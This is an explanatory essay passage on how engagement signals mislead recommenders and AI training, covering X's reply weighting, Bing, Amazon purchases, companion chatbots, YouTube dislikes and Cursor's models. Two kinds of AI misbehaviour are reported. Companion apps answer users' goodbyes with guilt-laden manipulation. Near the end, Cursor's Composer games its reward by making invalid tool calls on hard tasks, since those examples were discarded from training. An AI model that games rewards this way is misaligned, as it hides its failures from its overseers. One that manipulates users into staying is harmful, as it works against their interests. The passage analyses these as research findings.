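People liked and reposted posts that matched their values. Their replies followed this pattern much less, and Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that clashed with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded likes, reposts and replies, but code that Twitter released in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues therefore propose a feedback loop in which a Democrat argues with a post, X's algorithm predicts that this person will reply to similar posts and shows more of them, and the person argues again.

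Some accounts of the study claim more than its data support. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that people engage more with posts they disagree with than with posts they agree with. The table shows the reverse for likes and reposts, and even the negative figure for Democrats' replies is close to zero.

The evidence about replies is also thin. It comes from 24 hours in which 149 people reacted 961 times to posts with value labels. If 6.8% of those reactions were replies, there were only about 65. The partisan gap in amplification is better supported because it was replicated in a second, preregistered study, where the correlation was −0.199 for Democrats and +0.037 for Republicans.

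Because the study was observational, the gap could have other causes. A feed that promoted tradition and demoted caring for everyone would clash with the values of people who put caring first, regardless of what they replied to. Ziv Epstein told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that there might be more right-wing content on X, or that Democrats might be more inclined to reply to posts they disagree with. The paper calls for an experiment to test the loop. X could run one by no longer counting replies for a random group of users and checking whether their feeds moved closer to their values.

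Content that clashes with a person's values can still have true value for them. Someone who cares about protecting nature may want to know what their opponents are saying about it. Epstein speculated that many people want to see a diverse set of views, and he called a feed containing only agreement "a very scary and dark reality".

More direct evidence about replies came from Nikita Bier, who had until recently been X's head of product. Responding to the coverage on August 18, 2026, the day after the paper appeared, he wrote that the "reply predictor" had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait (posts designed to make them angry), and that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. Bier published no data with this statement, but he had been in a position to see X's internal tests, and he was confirming a fault in a product he had run. He added that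 a recent change had fixed the problem.

### Why large penalties don't correct a misread reply

*X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) lists the weights in X's formula, copied from X's public code in August. The penalties are much larger than the rewards. But each weight is multiplied by a predicted chance, as in the earlier example of the parking quarrel, so large penalties do not necessarily safeguard against angry replies.

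Consider two invented posts, an insult aimed at cyclists and a recipe for soup, both from accounts that the user follows:

| Action | Weight | Insult: chance | Insult: points | Recipe: chance | Recipe: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 5 | 10% | +0.500 | 1% | +0.050 |
| Like | 0.5 | 2% | +0.010 | 20% | +0.100 |
| Not interested | −43.2 | 0.2% | −0.086 | 0% | 0 |
| Report | −234 | 0.05% | −0.117 | 0% | 0 |
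| **Score** | | | **0.307** | | **0.150** |

The insult scores twice as high as the recipe, although ten times as many people would like the recipe. The insult still leads, by 0.286 to 0.192, if the December weights for a like (0.708) and for "not interested" (−55.72) replace the August ones and the other weights stay the same.

The penalties lower the score less than their size suggests because the actions they apply to are rare. According to a comment in X's code, reported in JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the weights allow for how often people take each action, so a rare action needs a large weight to have any effect on the score. After multiplication, the two penalties in the example subtract 0.203 points, while replies add 0.500.

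The insult would score the same as the recipe if the predicted chance of a "not interested" tap rose from 0.2% to about 0.56%. That depends on angry readers pressing the button, which may not work even for those who do. An angry reply alone counts as +5, whatever the button's weight, while an angry reply followed by a "not interested" tap totals 5 − 43.2 = −38.2.

X's model also makes these predictions separately for each user, so the people who argue most get the least protection. Two users might dislike the insult equally. One often argues with such posts and never touches the feedback buttons, so the model predicts a 30% chance of a reply and almost no chance of negative feedback, and the insult scores 1.5. The other never replies but has a 3% chance of tapping "not interested", so it scores about −1.3. JOPR explains that X's code squeezes negative totals into a narrow band just above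 zero, below every post with a positive total. The second user will probably never see the insult, and the first may see it at the top of the feed. The second user's dislike doesn't lower the insult's score for the first, because this part of the formula uses only the predictions for the person whose feed is being ranked.

Larger penalties would also push down any post that a few people dislike and many value, and they would still not help the user who only argues.

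Reducing the weight of a reply does address the cause. Before the August release, when a reply counted for 13.5, the insult would have scored 1.157 and the recipe 0.235, so the cut to 5 narrowed the gap considerably. In this example, the recipe would score higher than the insult if the weight fell below about 3.3. But a lower weight also reduces the scores of posts that receive congratulations or useful answers, because the formula doesn't distinguish these from furious replies.

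Twitter's experience before 2026 also suggests that penalties aren't enough. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that the formula Twitter released in 2023 already heavily penalized predicted negative feedback, but the problem with angry replies that Bier described came later.

### X's change for friends' posts

The change that Bier credits with fixing the problem dates from July 2026, when Social Media Today reported that he had announced "a small tweak" to make people's posts more visible to their mutuals (accounts that follow each other). He said that without it, the replies under a post had come to feel like a battleground full of strangers. In August he described the same change as a "15x boost" to the reply predictor for friends' posts and said it had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

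The code shows a smaller boost. According to JOPR, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, quadrupling it. The bonus applies only to original posts by mutuals.

Suppose the insult to cyclists comes from a stranger and the soup recipe from a friend. X multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, so the insult gets 0.230. The recipe scored 0.150 before the change and ranked below the insult, but with a reply weight of 20 it scores 0.300 and ranks above it.

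X did this without changing the sign of an angry reply to a stranger, which still adds to the score. The change makes friends' posts more competitive. It relies on a reasonable guess that replies between friends are friendlier than replies to strangers, so a reply to a friend has a higher likelihood ratio as evidence of satisfaction and should get more weight.

It is hard to judge whether ragebait fell by an order of magnitude, because Bier didn't say how X had defined or counted it. An Engadget reporter wrote in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* that their own feed suggested otherwise, but that is one person's impression. Epstein and colleagues collected their feeds almost two years before the change, so their data can't show whether ragebait fell.

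The guess about friends will also sometimes be wrong. If a friend posts the insult to cyclists and the predictions stay the same, the post's score rises from 0.307 to 1.807, and a user who tends to argue with that friend will see more posts they are likely to argue with.

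## Struggle and regret counted as satisfaction

People sometimes use a system more because it has served them badly. Someone who has to search three times for a pharmacy's opening hours may be only mildly annoyed, but the search engine records more use than if the first search had worked.

### The Bing bug

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a randomized test of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% in that group, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had set two long-term goals, a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search, so an engineer who looked only at these numbers might have kept the bug.

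Users who didn't find what they wanted searched again. They also clicked on more advertisements, which looked better next to bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses customers to its competitors.

They find the error by splitting the number of queries into three factors:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

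A session begins with a query and ends when the user has been inactive for 30 minutes. The experimenters decide how many users are in each group, so a change to the search engine can affect only the other two factors. With some invented figures, the bug might look like this:

| | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the bug | 10 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| With the bug | 9 | 2.5 | 22.5 |

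Queries per user rise by 12.5%, although people come back less often and have to work harder each time.

Kohavi and colleagues recommend increasing sessions per user, because satisfied people return. Queries per session are harder to interpret, because they may rise when people need more attempts and fall when people give up. A fall is therefore good only if people still complete their tasks. *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter from a later textbook on online experiments, says that Bing weighs revenue against measures of user experience, including sessions per user.

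Bad service can also reduce activity. *Effects of User Negative Experience in Mobile News Streaming* (2019) used logs from a news app whose users could report articles that had annoyed or disappointed them. After a bad article, people spent less time reading, left sooner and took longer to return. The effect probably differs from search because someone looking for a pharmacy's opening hours still needs them after a bad result, while a news reader can put the phone away.

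### Clicks and purchases that people regret

Online shops usually train their recommenders to treat a purchase as a positive reaction, although some buyers dislike what they bought. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) call such a case a false positive in *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation*. They counted about 7% of 2.7 million Amazon book purchases as false positives because the buyer later rated the book below 3 out of 5. In data from a Norwegian newspaper's website, they counted 59% of clicks as false positives because the reader left the article within ten seconds. The ten-second rule is rough, since some readers get all they wanted from the first line.

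To measure the damage, Wang and colleagues trained the same recommender twice, once on all the interactions and once without the false positives. They tested both versions on new interactions, also without the false positives. They measured recall, here the share of a user's good items in the test that appeared among the recommender's top 20 suggestions.

Including the false positives reduced recall for books from 0.0293 to 0.0265, a relative loss of 9.6%. For news it fell from 0.4040 to 0.3159, a loss of 21.8%, according to the revised figures in *Learning Robust Recommender from Noisy Implicit Feedback* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2021). The model trained without the false positives did better even though it had less data.

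Most buyers never leave a rating, so the researchers looked for a way to find false positives from the purchases alone. They used the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For a recorded purchase it is

loss = −ln(p)

where p is the recommender's predicted probability that this user would buy this item. A purchase it expected (p = 0.9) has a loss of about 0.1, and one it did not expect (p = 0.1) has a loss of 2.3. Early in training, false positives had larger losses on average than genuine ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because items a person dislikes resemble the items that person never chose. By the end of training the recommender had memorised both kinds and the difference was gone, so a filter has to act early.

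The method has two versions. One ignores the recorded positives with the largest losses, gradually increasing the number ignored from zero to a fixed limit. The other keeps every purchase but multiplies its loss by p^β. With β = 0.2, the expected purchase above keeps 98% of its weight and the unexpected one keeps 63%. Across three recommenders and three datasets, the two versions improved accuracy by 2.5% to 14.4% on average, depending on the recommender.

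These are useful gains, but the method is not good at recognising regret. On the book data, the first version discarded nearly half of the false positives, but only about 10% of the purchases it discarded were false positives, roughly twice the share expected from discarding at random. The loss measures how surprising a purchase is, not whether the buyer liked it. It is small when a devoted reader of detective novels buys the latest one and hates it, and large when the same reader buys poetry for the first time and loves it.

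Like the methods for learning from feedback of unknown sign, this method also needs an assumption about the feedback. Wang and colleagues assume that most recorded positives are genuine. Under their ten-second rule, this was false for the news clicks, and the news data showed the smallest improvement.

### One-star ratings recorded as positive

Researchers often discard the ratings that would expose these errors. Many recommendation models accept only a record of whether a person interacted with an item. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey, lists converting ratings into such records among the most common ways of transforming feedback.

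*Collaborative Memory Network for Recommendation Systems* (2018) uses ratings of one to five stars from Epinions, a product review site. It converts every rating to a 1 and uses a 0 where a user did not rate a product. A one-star rating therefore trains the model in the same direction as a five-star rating.

The test used the same rule as the training, so it couldn't detect the reversed signal. For each user, the researchers set aside one product the user had rated and checked how high the model ranked it among 100 others. The model scored better for ranking that product higher, even if the user had given it one star.

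There are reasons to count every rating as positive. *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation* (2018) deliberately did this in part of its analysis, to imitate a bookseller who knows what customers bought but not whether they liked it. A low rating can also be evidence of interest. Someone who gives a horror film two stars chose to watch it, and probably likes horror more than someone who has never watched any. But this only justifies recommending other horror films, and a model with the actual ratings could learn both that the person likes horror and that this film disappointed them.

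A common alternative is to set a threshold, such as four stars, and count only ratings at or above it as positive. According to the survey, this drops lower ratings from the data instead of recording them as negative. Bad ratings no longer count as positive, but the model can't distinguish a product the user hated from one the user never saw.

### Time that people wish they had not spent

A person can regret a click without buying or rating anything. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses "tolerance" for cases in which someone starts on a recommended item out of curiosity, continues for a while and finds they didn't want it. Most recommenders record this as a successful click.

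The researchers ran two surveys through a Chinese website for software developers. They received 6,644 and 3,864 responses, of which 5,556 and 2,879 were valid. The questions described situations instead of asking about "tolerance", because people answer abstract questions unreliably. About 90% of respondents agreed that opening a product page and doing nothing further means a person isn't truly interested. 59% said they felt frustrated, annoyed or that they had wasted their time when they spent a long time on something and then realised they weren't interested. 70% said they would eventually stop using the platform if this kept happening.

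That last figure probably overstates how many people would leave, because saying they would quit a hypothetical bad service is much easier than giving up an app their friends use.

Zou and colleagues therefore also looked at behaviour. On Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, users who made many clicks that led to nothing in one week were more likely to click less the following week. This is weak evidence, because anyone who clicks unusually often in one week will probably click less in the next anyway.

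Their experiments on a Chinese video service are more convincing. The service's ranking model had counted every click as positive. Under the new rules, a click was fully positive only if the person then watched a larger share of the video than they usually did. For two groups of users, shorter views became negative. For two others they stayed positive but counted for less, depending on how far the viewing fell below the person's usual share. Each group had 80,000 users, and the researchers compared it with a control group for seven days:

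| Treatment of shorter views | Users returning the next day | Time on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Negative (group 1) | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| Negative (group 2) | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| Weakly positive (group 3) | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Weakly positive (group 4) | +0.58% | −1.77% |

On average, more people came back in all four groups, although three of the groups spent less time on the platform. Users probably had not valued some of the lost time.

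The effects are small, and the daily change in the number of people returning varied from −1.82% to +2.70%, so any one group's average could be luck. But more people returned than in the control group on 21 of the 28 days, which is harder to explain by chance. Nobody in the experiments was asked whether they were satisfied. People may also return out of habit or because they have no alternative, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge.

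### Conversation length as a reward

Chatbot developers have also used user activity as a training signal. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research did this on its app, where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The researchers wanted labels they could collect without paying anyone to judge the replies.

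Their simplest rule labelled a chatbot's reply 1 if the user sent another message and 0 if the conversation ended there. They trained a reward model on these labels. The chatbot then wrote four possible replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest score. With 12 million labelled replies, this method made conversations about 51% longer.

In the shoe store, this rule would give the wrong size a 1, because the shopper writes back to complain, and the right size a 0 if the shopper buys a pair and leaves. The rule suits Chai's app better because users come there for the conversation itself.

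The app also had a retry button, which asked for a different reply. Irvine and colleagues used this for a second kind of label and compared three reward models on new users over 30 days:

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Continue and not press retry | +16.8% | +30.3% |

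The figures in the last column are uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points. Rewarding continued conversation brought more people back than using no reward model, so the signal was not reversed overall on this app. But it was crude, since avoiding replies that users rejected kept about twice as many extra users while hardly lengthening the conversations. The two labels worked best together, which suggests that each contained information the other lacked.

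Rewarding longer conversations can also favour content that is bad for the user. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chats of people who had fallen into delusions while talking to chatbots. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long, on average, as it did after other messages. The romance may not have caused the extra length, but a reward model trained on whether people continue would still score such messages highly.

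### Companion apps that hold users back

Users who say goodbye are stating unusually clearly what they want, and any messages they send afterward are hard to read as simple enjoyment. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, respond when users say goodbye.

Researchers first tested six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, the companions tried to keep the user from leaving in 37.4% of their replies, for instance by appealing to guilt or ignoring the goodbye. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never did this. The test can't show whether the companies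 wrote this behaviour into their apps or whether it came from training.

The researchers then measured its effect on people. They had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion they had built on GPT-4, and then send a goodbye. The companion answered with one of six replies, chosen at random, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read such an exchange and rated how likely they would be to quit the app, on a scale from 0 to 100:

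| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm and says "you're not going" | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 70.0 |

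All five manipulative replies led to more messages than the neutral one. De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt when they read the reply, and tested which feelings explained the extra messages. Anger explained part of the increase for all five replies, and curiosity also explained part of it for the reply that promised "one more thing". Enjoyment and guilt didn't explain the increase.

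Participants reported these feelings only after the conversation ended, so this analysis can't show what caused what. A further experiment with 1,160 people gives firmer evidence about the "one more thing" reply. Among those who had talked for 15 minutes, the reply raised average curiosity from 52 to 68 out of 100, but enjoyment was about the same with it (57) as without it (58).

The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had written again after a manipulative reply. In about 75% of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were being polite. One participant asked, "Are you threatening me?" A system that labels a reply as good whenever the user writes back would count all of these replies as successes.

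The experiment was partly artificial because participants said goodbye when the researchers told them to, and some may not have wanted to leave. Someone who needed to be somewhere might be harder to keep in the conversation, but someone who had talked to the same companion for months might find it harder to go.

Counting return visits, the measure that exposes the Bing bug, would probably also reveal the problem with the most aggressive replies, since people who read them were much more inclined to quit. But it might miss the problem with the "one more thing" reply, which people rated as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. That reply produced by far the most messages and no measurable rise in the intention to quit.

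The extra messages that followed "one more thing" weren't evidence that people were more satisfied, and an app that rewarded those messages would learn to delay every goodbye. A single delay may do no harm, since it lasted about 80 seconds and people enjoyed themselves no less.

### When longer use does show satisfaction

Longer use is good evidence of satisfaction if dissatisfied people would have stopped. This is roughly true of the news app, where readers left sooner after a bad article. It is less true when someone has a task to finish, because failing gives them a reason to continue.

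Even within one product, the same behaviour can have either meaning. Hassan, White and colleagues (2014), in *Struggling or Exploring?*, point out that a person in a long search session may be unable to find what they need or may be exploring on purpose. Someone planning a holiday in Lisbon might happily make twenty searches, but someone who makes twenty searches about a broken printer is probably struggling.

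*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) found that users became less satisfied as programming conversations with chatbots got longer, typically because the first answers had missed what the user needed and the rest of the conversation went into fixing errors. But *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) reports that users can be more satisfied when a chatbot recovers from an early mistake than when it is mediocre throughout. It also reports that satisfaction fell most when users kept making clear, consistent requests and the answers became less relevant. Two conversations of equal length can therefore need opposite labels, depending on whether the answers improved.

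Returning to an earlier topic is a better sign of satisfaction than taking more steps to finish one task. *MemUse* (2026) analysed 1,270 conversations that 29 users had rated. Users were slightly more satisfied with conversations that continued topics from earlier ones, even after accounting for the length of the chatbot's answers and how specific they were to the user. The effect shrank when the answers were long, and long answers that failed to address the earlier topic made people less satisfied.

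A customer who returns to the shoe store in spring to buy sandals is therefore better evidence of good service than one who sends ten messages about one pair of running shoes. Even the return visit is weak evidence if no other shop stocks the customer's size.

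## Complaints and failures missing from the training data

In the cases so far, a system recorded a reaction with the wrong sign. Complaints and failures can also disappear before training, and the remaining data can make a bad choice look like the best one.

### How a bad choice can look perfect

Suppose an assistant that books restaurant tables can either use the restaurant's website or make an automated phone call. The website works 8 times in 10. The phone call works only 4 times in 10, because many people hang up on a recorded voice, and a hang-up crashes the software before it writes anything to the log. The reward is +1 for a booked table and −1 for a failure:

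| | Website | Phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in 10 attempts | 8 | 4 |
| Attempts in the log | 10 | 4 |
| Average reward, all attempts | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Average reward, logged attempts | +0.6 | +1.0 |

According to the log, phone calls never fail, so an assistant that picks the method with the better logged average will phone every restaurant.

A reversed signal could produce the same average of +1.0 for phone calls if the software logged each hang-up as +1. But an engineer could then find the six failed calls in the log. If the software drops the hang-ups instead, the log contains only the four calls that booked a table.

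Losing failures does less harm if every option loses the same share of them. If the log lost half of all failures, it would show 8 successes in 9 attempts for the website and 4 in 7 for the phone, so the website would still look better. The ranking can change when one option loses a larger share of its failures than another.

### Whether pressing "dislike" does anything

Recommender systems receive few complaints, even before any are lost from the data. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) analysed a month of viewing on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. About 29% of users pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report" at least once, and over 95% of those users did so on fewer than 1% of the videos they saw.

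Missing complaints can't be inferred from watch time. The share of a video that people watched had the same distribution for videos they complained about as for the rest. When people saw a video for a second time, they watched for 10.7 seconds on average if they then complained about it and 10.5 seconds if they never did. Kuaishou also showed about 8% of the complaining users a video they had already complained about.

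A researcher can test whether complaints change what a recommender shows by sending them for some people and withholding them for others. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did this on YouTube for a 2022 study. According to its report, *Does this button work?*, 22,722 volunteers took part, and the data covered about 568 million videos. A browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to each video and randomly assigned volunteers to groups. The button triggered one of YouTube's own controls in the background for four of the groups and sent nothing for a control group.

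The control group is important because recommendations change over time anyway. A person who rejects a war video may also stop watching war videos, and without a comparison, researchers would attribute the combined effect to the button.

For Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, research assistants compared about 40,000 pairs of videos, each made up of one a volunteer had rejected and one YouTube recommended later. They counted the later video as a bad recommendation if it was too similar to the rejected one. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

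A model trained on the assistants' judgments estimated that about 2.3% of the recommendations people saw in the control group were bad, or 23 in every 1,000. If the 11% reduction applied to all recommendations, pressing "Not interested" would leave 20 or 21 of those 23.

YouTube's spokesperson told Gizmodo that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. This is a fair objection to part of Mozilla's measure. In one of Mozilla's examples, a volunteer rejected a list of scary twist endings and YouTube later suggested a list of scary opening scenes, which someone who rejected the first list might still want.

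The objection doesn't explain why rejected channels came back. In the control group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. "Don't recommend channel" reduced this to about 0.1%, though a viewer would expect zero. Some volunteers may have gone back to the channel themselves, but Mozilla thinks this is unlikely to explain every case.

Another audit of YouTube found much larger effects. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used 139 automated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as antitheism or right-wing politics, and then tried 40 times to get rid of the topic using a single method. The last column shows how much the topic's share of homepage recommendations fell, averaged over four topics:

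| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike a watched video | 12% | 45% |

"Not interested" was the least effective control in Mozilla's study and the most effective in Liu and colleagues' study. Liu and colleagues used automated accounts, which were far more persistent than most people and didn't watch anything else that might have revived the topic. Mozilla's volunteers could reject one video and watch a similar one an hour later. Liu and colleagues also measured the 88% only on the homepage. In the recommendations beside a playing video, they found no significant effect from any control, and Mozilla also found a weaker effect there.

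Some participants interviewed by Li and colleagues also said they had to press "Not interested" repeatedly before an app adjusted. It was the explicit feedback that participants used most, mentioned by 21 of the 34.

An audit of TikTok's mobile app also found that the "Not interested" button had a strong effect. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, copied one account's viewing history onto several new accounts so that all of them started with the same interests. In a test with cooking videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that watched each one and then marked it "Not interested". TikTok evidently gave the button more weight than the viewing that came before it.

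The effect didn't always last. Kaplan and colleagues ran 15 longer tests on cooking, fitness and sports betting, in which some accounts rejected a topic for 200 videos and then began watching it again. In 5 of the 15 tests, accounts that had used "Not interested" before they resumed watching later saw significantly more of the topic than accounts that kept pressing the button. Among accounts that had only skipped videos, this happened in 11 of 15. A recommender should respond when people change their minds, but someone trying to give up gambling may want a rejection to stay in effect after a brief lapse.

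The evidence on Instagram and X is weaker. *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), by the children's advocacy group Fairplay, describes a test in which an account for a fictional teenager rejected a series of videos of graphic injuries. Instagram then showed the account more of them, including videos of people breaking bones. The test had no comparison account that didn't reject the videos, so it can't show whether rejecting them reduced the number shown. Hays (2024), in *Elon Musk's tweets about politics appear in X users' feeds*, reports that Musk's posts more than doubled on one test account after it selected "not interested in Elon Musk". But his posts were also increasing on accounts that had not selected it, in one case from 2 posts in a session to 22.

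All these results may soon be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) warns that findings about TikTok reproduce poorly, and that explicit feedback given through the website may have no effect.

Many complaints never reach a platform because the controls are hard to find. Liu and colleagues estimated from a survey that 44% of adult YouTube users in the US didn't know that "Not interested" existed. On TikTok, the button is in the share menu or appears after a long press. With Mozilla's own one-click button, feedback rose from 37 to 80 responses per 1,000 videos watched. People varied so much that this difference could have been due to chance, but among those who gave feedback 50 times or fewer, the rise from 23 to 50 was statistically significant.

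### Training a recommender on what not to show

A complaint can also go unused after the platform has logged it. Large recommenders usually pick a few hundred candidates before ranking them, and many of the retrieval models that do the picking train only on items that people reacted to positively. For each such item y, training tries to reduce

loss = −ln p(y | s)

where s is a summary of the user's history and p(y | s) is the probability that the model recommends y out of the whole catalogue.

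A disliked video adds nothing to this loss. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, raising those of the enjoyed videos slightly lowers all the others, but the loss treats a disliked video the same as one the user never saw. The ranking stage may still push the disliked video down the list, though some unwanted videos get through.

Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, describe how Google added dislikes to the training of a retrieval model. For each disliked item, they add a "not-to-recommend" loss:

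loss = −ln(1 − p(y | s))

If the model gives a disliked video a probability of 0.9, the loss is 2.3. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.001 it is only 0.001. With a weight r for each positive item and w for each negative one, the total is

total loss = −Σ r × ln p(y | s) − Σ w × ln(1 − p(y | s))

where the first sum covers the positive items and the second covers the negative ones.

Keeping the original loss and giving disliked items a negative weight could destabilise training, though it might seem simpler. The loss for a disliked item would then be ln p, which has no lower limit, so the adjustments could become very large. Cutting the probability of a disliked video from one in a million to one in a billion would lower the loss by 6.9, although the user would almost certainly never see the video either way. With the not-to-recommend loss, the same cut lowers the loss by only about a millionth.

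Google tested this on a short-video platform with billions of users. The table shows the change in how often people disliked something on the homepage, compared with a model that made no use of dislikes:

| Treatment of dislikes | Change in dislike rate |
|---|---|
| Remove disliked videos from the user's history | −0.84% |
| Mark dislikes in the history, but don't train on them | −0.34% (not significant) |
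| Mark dislikes in the history and train on them | −2.44% |

Fewer dislikes could mean that people were happier or that they had stopped using the dislike button. The number of users who dismissed a recommendation also fell, by 2.05%, while the number of viewers fell by only 0.14%. Since Google hadn't trained the model on dismissals, this supports the view that people were seeing fewer videos they didn't want. Repeated dislikes of the same creator fell by 9.6%.

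The overall effects are small partly because the ranking stage was already responding to dislikes. To test retrieval alone, Wang and colleagues simulated users who had just watched a video for a long time and then either disliked it or did nothing more. The original model recommended as many similar videos after a dislike as without one. Marking dislikes in the history reduced similar videos by about 23%, and also training the model on them reduced videos with similar content by 60.8% and videos from the same creator by 64.1%.

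In a separate experiment, the researchers used skipped videos, which are much more common than disliked ones, as negative examples. Google's measure of overall enjoyment rose by 0.40%.

A dislike alone doesn't show which other videos a recommender should avoid. Somebody who dislikes a pasta video may be tired of pasta or just annoyed by the presenter. In *When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled the reasons for people's dislikes and trained a system to predict them from the video and the viewer's history. In a live deployment, quick skips fell by 9.4% and watch time rose by 6.2%. The fall in skips is the more useful result because watch time revealed little about complaints on Kuaishou.

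### Why platforms limit the power of complaints

People can organise to complain about something harmless, so platforms have good reason not to act on every complaint. In March and April 2023, groups of Twitter accounts exploited the recommender by unfollowing, muting, blocking and reporting the same target. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, explains that this lowered the target's reputation score. According to Dark Reading's *Twitter 'Shadow Ban' Bug Gets Official CVE*, mass blocking could keep specific users out of other people's feeds.

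Twitter replied that it had deliberately let these reactions affect ranking and that this was not a security flaw. A recommender has to count complaints for them to do any good, but counting them is dangerous when it lets a small group decide what everyone else sees.

Suppose a platform ranks accounts by adding 1 for each like and subtracting 50 for each block. A hundred people coordinating in a group chat could cancel 5,000 likes on a local newspaper's account by blocking it. Ignoring blocks would prevent this attack, but the platform would also lose the blocks that honestly warn about a scam.

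A better compromise is to give a complaint its full effect on the feed of the person who made it and a much smaller effect on everyone else's. The hundred people would stop seeing the newspaper, and its other readers would hardly notice. X's ranking formula already works partly this way, because its large negative weights apply to predictions about the individual user. Protecting people who never complain still requires some shared effect, so a platform has to decide how many independent complaints count as a warning.

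### Cursor's Tab model

Software that writes code can also lose evidence of its own failures. Cursor, the programming-tool company described earlier, first trained on live users with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward, which is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

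0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's Tab model gets a higher average reward for making a suggestion than for staying silent if the chance of acceptance, p, is above 25%, and a lower one if p is below 25%. If Cursor had discarded the rejections, the average reward for a suggestion would have been 0.75p, which is positive whenever there is any chance of acceptance, so the model would have learned to interrupt constantly. Trained with the rejections included, the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

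### How Composer avoided bad marks

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, which carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Users typically react within an hour of an edit, so their reactions can be used in the five-hour training cycle described earlier.

Jackson and colleagues compared versions of the model on live users in March 2026 and reported three gains for Composer 1.5. Its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came with 10.3% less delay. The gains are modest, and the post gives no margins of error. Some users may have sent fewer dissatisfied messages because they gave up without complaining, but this is less likely to explain the whole result, since more edits also stayed in users' code.

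Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative reward without doing better work. Both are examples of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend.

The first involved tool calls, which are the instructions a model sends to other software, for example to open a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer therefore never received a negative reward for these examples, and it learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

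Some invented numbers show why it did this only on hard tasks. Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and a discarded example earns nothing:

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90% | 20% |
| Average reward for trying | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Reward for a broken call (discarded) | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for a broken call (after the repair) | −1 | −1 |

Training can make a model produce more broken calls without ever rewarding one. Suppose the model makes a genuine attempt at a hard task 95% of the time and a broken call the other 5%. Most of the attempts fail, and each failure makes the model less likely to try. If attempts fall to 90%, broken calls rise to 10%, because the two must add up to 100%.

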